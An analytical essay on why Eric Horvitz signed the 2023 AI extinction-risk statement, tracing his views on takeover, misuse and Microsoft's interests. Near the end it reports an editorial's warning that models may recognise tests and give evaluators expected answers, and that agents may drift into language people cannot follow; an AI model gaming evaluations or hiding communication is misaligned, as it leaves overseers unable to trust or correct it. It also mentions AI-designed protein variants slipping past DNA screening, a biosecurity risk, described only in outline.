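Signers of longer texts can disagree with more of what they sign. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They wrote to 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost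 every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows how a person can sign a long letter because its general direction seems right. Hendrycks's May 2023 statement covers little besides extinction, so people had fewer details to object to but also fewer other reasons to sign.

### Refusing the pause

*Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts* (Mathews, 2023) is an interview with Horvitz that Fortune published on 30 April 2023, a month before the statement. Mathews asked him about the pause letter and whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could be existentially dangerous. He talked about the letter but did not directly answer the question about existential danger.

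Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and wanted new regulators, independent audits and public money for safety research. They cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4 that Horvitz had co-written, as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

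Horvitz told Mathews that he respected the signers and found their concern reasonable. He also granted that nobody yet understood everything that went on inside these models. But he called the request "very ill-defined", doubted that a pause was feasible and thought six months too short to mean much. He wanted to know exactly which activities should stop, and what the downsides of stopping would be compared with investigating further. He preferred to "jump in, as opposed to pause", by investing more in understanding, guiding "and even regulating" the technology.

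None of this conflicts with signing the 2023 statement, which doesn't mention a pause. Hendrycks had left out remedies so that people who disagreed about them could all sign. Altman had also criticised the pause letter and then signed the statement. Similarly, a virologist can call pandemics a global priority and oppose a ban on studying dangerous viruses because she expects the studies to lead to vaccines.

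Horvitz said he would like to see "an acceleration of research and development" rather than a pause. Development makes AI systems more capable as well as better understood. If the danger comes from capability, faster development could increase the risk that he agreed a month later to treat as a priority. His position is consistent if he expected the gains in understanding to outweigh the added danger. Supporters of a pause doubted that they would, but their disagreement with him was about how to reduce the risk.

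### Ranking takeover last

A later answer in the interview is harder to reconcile with the signature. Mathews asked what concerned Horvitz most and least about these models. He said he was least concerned with "science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over, in which machines outsmart people and people cannot escape. He was perhaps most concerned about disinformation, manipulation and impersonation by "bad human actors", which were already happening. Elsewhere in the interview he said such uses could erode democracies, because democracies depend on informed citizens.

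Strictly, Horvitz ranked this danger last rather than denying it, and a person may rank a danger last and still think it deserves a great deal of work. The question was also about the models of 2023, whereas the Center for AI Safety presented its statement as a warning about advanced, future systems. Horvitz told Mathews that he was uncertain whether large language models would lead to human-like intelligence. He could have thought that some later system might take over, even if he found the idea absurd for GPT-4.

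The ranking looks stranger in terms of expected deaths. If Horvitz had measured his concern that way and put the chance of a takeover that killed everyone at even 0.1%, takeover would have been near the top of his list. To rank below a problem expected to kill 100,000 people, it would need a probability of less than one in 80,000. The comparison is rough, because most of the harm from disinformation isn't deaths. Still, he must have either thought takeover extremely unlikely or measured concern by something else, such as how soon the harm would come or how sure he was of it. It is quite possible that he used another measure, since people often name immediate problems when asked what worries them.

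Horvitz could also have signed with misuse in mind, in which case his views on takeover would be irrelevant. He told Mathews that bad actors and adversaries would always use AI as a weapon, and that this was coming faster than he and his colleagues had thought. But the misuses he named would damage democracies, and he described none that could kill everyone.

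## Explanations for the 2023 signature

Horvitz does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed the 2023 statement, though he may have done so on social media or in an unreported talk. His reasons therefore have to be inferred from what he said before and afterwards. GPT-4 may have changed his mind about the danger. He may have believed all along that even a small risk deserves work, or he may have been thinking of misuse. Critics of the statement would add that signing it suited Microsoft. More than one of these explanations could be true.

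### Whether GPT-4 changed his mind

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released the statement, Horvitz published an essay, *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, on the blog of his employer, Microsoft. It introduces 20 essays by experts for whom he had arranged early, confidential access to GPT-4. He writes that the model left him "awestruck". The improvement over GPT-3.5, the model that most ChatGPT users then knew, felt to him like a "phase transition", a physics term for an abrupt change such as water turning to ice. He thought GPT-4's successors would probably make further jumps.

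This could have affected his view of the risk, because his earlier doubts rested partly on slow progress. In October 2015 he and Dietterich had seen surprisingly little progress towards general intelligence. GPT-4 was also a kind of AI that he understood less well. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) contrasts the systems of his early career, which worked on clear principles of probability, with neural networks, whose detailed operation largely "remains a mystery". A researcher who has seen progress speed up and understanding fall behind has good reason to be less confident that people will keep control of AI.

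The timing fits this explanation poorly. Horvitz dates his team's studies of GPT-4 to August 2022, so he had been familiar with the model for about eight months when he told Fortune in April 2023 that AI takeover was among the things that concerned him least. If GPT-4 led him to believe that AI might kill everyone, this must have happened in the next month. In the essay, he asks about jobs, credit for artists, malicious actors and unintended consequences, but he doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

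A smaller change of mind would be harder to detect. Suppose his estimate of the chance of extinction had risen from 0.01% to 0.1% (both figures are invented). This tenfold increase might have turned an academic question into a priority for him. But he would still have been 99.9% sure it wouldn't happen, and could have sincerely continued to say that takeover did not much worry him.

GPT-4 might also have changed only Horvitz's view of the timing. A danger of the same size deserves more attention once the systems that could cause it seem closer, because there is less time to prepare. His awe at the model is much better evidence for this smaller change than for a change of mind about the danger itself.

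### Whether his view stayed the same

In their October 2015 article, Horvitz and Dietterich had already called for research on every route to loss of control, even if readers thought the risks were very small and distant. If Horvitz still held this view in 2023, his signature needs no special explanation. The 2015 letter does not show whether he would have signed a stronger text that year.

But he had asked for study in 2015, and the 2023 sentence asks for more than study. A university can pay for a research programme, but a global priority on the level of pandemics needs money and attention from governments. Eleven months after signing, Horvitz went somewhat further than asking for study. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) wrote as leaders of the Stanford study that he had founded. The last of their ten recommendations is to "prioritize the scrutiny of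 potential catastrophic outcomes". They want researchers to simulate such outcomes in advance and to attack AI systems to find weaknesses. They also want failsafe designs, and laws to keep companies from deploying powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence.

Horvitz and colleagues name two kinds of catastrophe: a fast-spreading pathogen designed with AI, and a path towards "inescapable dependencies or irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". The second is much worse than the "even temporary losses of control" that he and Dietterich had written of in 2015.

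This is the closest match in his published work to the 2023 sentence, but the match is partial. Catastrophe is one item in a list with no stated ranking, which also includes professors moving into industry. The recommendations do not mention extinction, and the three co-authors may have supplied some of the wording.

Horvitz had sounded quite different a couple of months earlier. In an early 2024 interview for The Doctor's Art podcast, *Human Flourishing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a host read him a warning by the investor Ian Hogarth that a future AI might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Horvitz replied at length about curiosity and the good life, then said he kept calling the problems "rough edges versus catastrophes" because he believed people would "always remain as overseers in control of these technologies."

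That statement is at least as firm as anything he said in 2015 or 2023. Yet by April he had put his name to a call for work on the outcome he had just said would not happen. This was the third time he had combined confidence with precaution, which makes the 2023 signature look less like an exception. He seems to think it reasonable to expect people to keep control and still ask them to prepare for losing it.

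The reasons he gave for his confidence were not strong. When the host asked whether he lay awake worrying, Horvitz said that history reassured him. People had made and adapted to tools for over 100,000 years, among them language, electricity and air transport, and had mostly benefited. This is a fair reason to expect that people will find good uses for AI, but a poor reason to expect that they will keep control of it, because an aeroplane doesn't choose its own destination or help to design the next aeroplane. People who worry about losing control of AI are worried about these differences between AI and earlier tools.

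### Whether he had misuse in mind

Horvitz's clearest worry before he signed was that people would use AI to do harm, though none of the misuses he named in the April 2023 interview could kill everyone. He later named a deadlier one in *Flourishing in the age of AI*, an undated episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI* that appears to come from 2024. Asked for his top concern about AI, he gave two: that disinformation would leave his grandchildren unable to tell what was true, and that "malevolent actors" would use AI to design new toxins or more dangerous pathogens. He called these short- to medium-term concerns.

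He has also done research on the second. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders, largely by comparing them with sequences known to be harmful, so that nobody can simply buy the genetic code for a dangerous protein. AI tools for designing proteins can write a variant whose sequence looks unfamiliar, much as a student can paraphrase an essay to get it past a plagiarism detector. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this with four DNA companies. Horvitz is the last of the paper's twelve authors. Thousands of variants got through the screening. The team then developed software updates that greatly improved detection, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's own page on the work.

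He told the story in an October 2025 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the student newspaper, The Tech, covered in *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils*. A government official had compared the discovery to a "zero-day", a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix. The official suggested that the team not distribute its paper, and the team held it back.

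This research shows that he takes biological misuse seriously, but it came too late to reveal much about his thinking in May 2023. According to The Tech (2025), he began it while preparing for a workshop at an October 2023 summit, apparently after he had signed. He might have become interested in the subject that summer. Toxins also don't spread from person to person, so the research is more relevant to poisoning than to extinction. A fast-spreading pathogen is a more plausible cause, although Horvitz has not said that one could kill everybody.

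One earlier hint comes from October 2015, when he and Dietterich warned against connecting autonomous systems to machines that synthesise biologically active molecules. He had therefore thought about AI and biological harm long before the statement, though the danger there was a poorly supervised machine, not a criminal.

The misuse explanation also depends on how he read the sentence. If he took "from AI" to imply a rogue system, as Lazar and colleagues did, his fear of misuse cannot explain why he signed. Nobody has reported what Hendrycks or anyone else told him the sentence meant. There is little evidence for the misuse explanation from before he signed, though it is attractive because it would completely remove the apparent contradiction.

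### Whether it served Microsoft

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed the statement. Critics suspected that executives like him and Horvitz had something to gain. The Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms AI already causes. Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it drew attention away from exploited workers and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he has no intention of starting.

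The first part of the argument is Meyer's point about publicity, that the warning makes a company's technology sound powerful, which may please investors and customers. The second is about regulation. Lazar and colleagues wrote that industry leaders had proposed rules that would "further cement their power", and that the public should be wary of people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters." For example, if a government required a licence to train large models and getting one cost $20 million, Microsoft could easily afford it, but the cost would keep most start-ups out of the market.

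The other names on the statement weaken this explanation of the effort as a whole. The Center for AI Safety lists Andrew Barto, a retired professor at the University of Massachusetts, and Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard. Its press release also mentions philosophers, economists and pandemic scientists. Most such people stand to gain little or nothing from rules that favour Microsoft. Rushkoff himself told Popular Science that "most of them" meant well. But a disinterested lawyer's signature is no evidence of why a company's executive signed, so this argument defends the statement much better than it defends any particular signer from industry.

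No known evidence shows why Horvitz signed. Two senior Microsoft executives signed the statement, which might mean that the company approved, or only that they agreed with it. Horvitz's essay of the same day fits poorly with the idea that the aim was to advertise Microsoft's power through fear, since he used the company's blog to write about flourishing. He has addressed the profit motive only in general terms. On The Doctor's Art, he said that profits should come from solving hard problems for people and the planet, and that scientific curiosity was the real force behind AI. That view is convenient for a Microsoft executive, but it may be sincere.

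A commercial motive could also account for either Horvitz's signature or his doubt, so it does not help in deciding which reflects what he believes. Microsoft might benefit when its chief scientist warns about extinction, because the warning makes AI sound powerful and the company sound responsible. It might also benefit when he says that people will always stay in control, because that reassures customers.

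A signature would be more informative if it went against the interests of the signer's employer. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. An AI company executive who signed it would be asking for a limit on what their own company could build. The 2023 statement asked for no such limit, so anyone in the industry could sign it without going against their employer's interests.

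### What he has said since

Since signing, Horvitz has spoken about AI often and mostly with optimism. In November 2023 he appeared on a podcast for business leaders run by Microsoft, his employer. The summary in *Eric Horvitz on the Possibilities of Generative AI for Human Thriving* (2023) presents AI as a tool that will help people flourish. His June 2024 essay, *A Moment in Time for AI*, lists biosecurity, privacy, fairness, reliability and the integrity of information among the recognised risks, but not extinction or loss of control.

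At MIT in October 2025, Horvitz worried about biosecurity and about AI weakening people's agency and creativity. He wanted more programs that suggest changes to an essay someone has written, as opposed to writing the whole essay for them. In February 2026 he spoke at Stanford about deepfakes and cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's. He also said that AI companies would eventually resemble electricity suppliers, apparently meaning that they cannot guarantee the safety of everything their customers do with the product. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) described the event as a counter-narrative to doomsday scenarios, and a student in the audience was glad to hear something less alarmist.

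If GPT-4 had frightened Horvitz into signing, he would probably have said more about extinction than he did. His audiences partly explain why he said so little, because business podcasts and medical hosts tend to ask about work and health. But they don't fully explain it, because when the host of Pioneers of AI asked him an open question about his top concern, he chose disinformation and biosecurity. That answer is consistent with the misuse explanation, and also with the possibility that he still thought loss of control was unlikely but worth some work.

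His most recent warning is harder to classify. In June 2026 he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in the journal *Science*, which TechRadar reported in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (2026). They wrote that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". In 2015 Horvitz had treated machines that design their successors as a speculative possibility and had doubted that they would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he now described the process as already happening. As TechRadar tells it, though, the danger he and West see is that people will understand less and less of what the systems do, not that intelligence will suddenly leap.

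Horvitz and West expect this to happen in several ways. A system may perform better after other systems have redesigned it, while nobody can say why. AI agents that mostly talk to one another may drift away from language that people can follow. Models may also learn to recognise a test and give the answers their evaluators expect, so that good results no longer show how the models would behave in use. Meanwhile, the systems learn more and more about their users' fears and habits. Horvitz and West want systems that help build other systems to produce explanations people can check, without requiring people to understand every parameter. They also want tests that resemble real use. They raise the possibility that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

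This is in tension with his remark in early 2024 that people would always remain in control. People who no longer understand a system may still be able to switch it off, but they may not know when they should. He had also raised the worry about lack of understanding with *New Scientist* in 2009. If he still had this worry in May 2023, he had a reason to sign that concerned control as well as misuse. He had raised it with *Fortune* a month earlier, but as a reason to invest in research, and he did not connect it with extinction.
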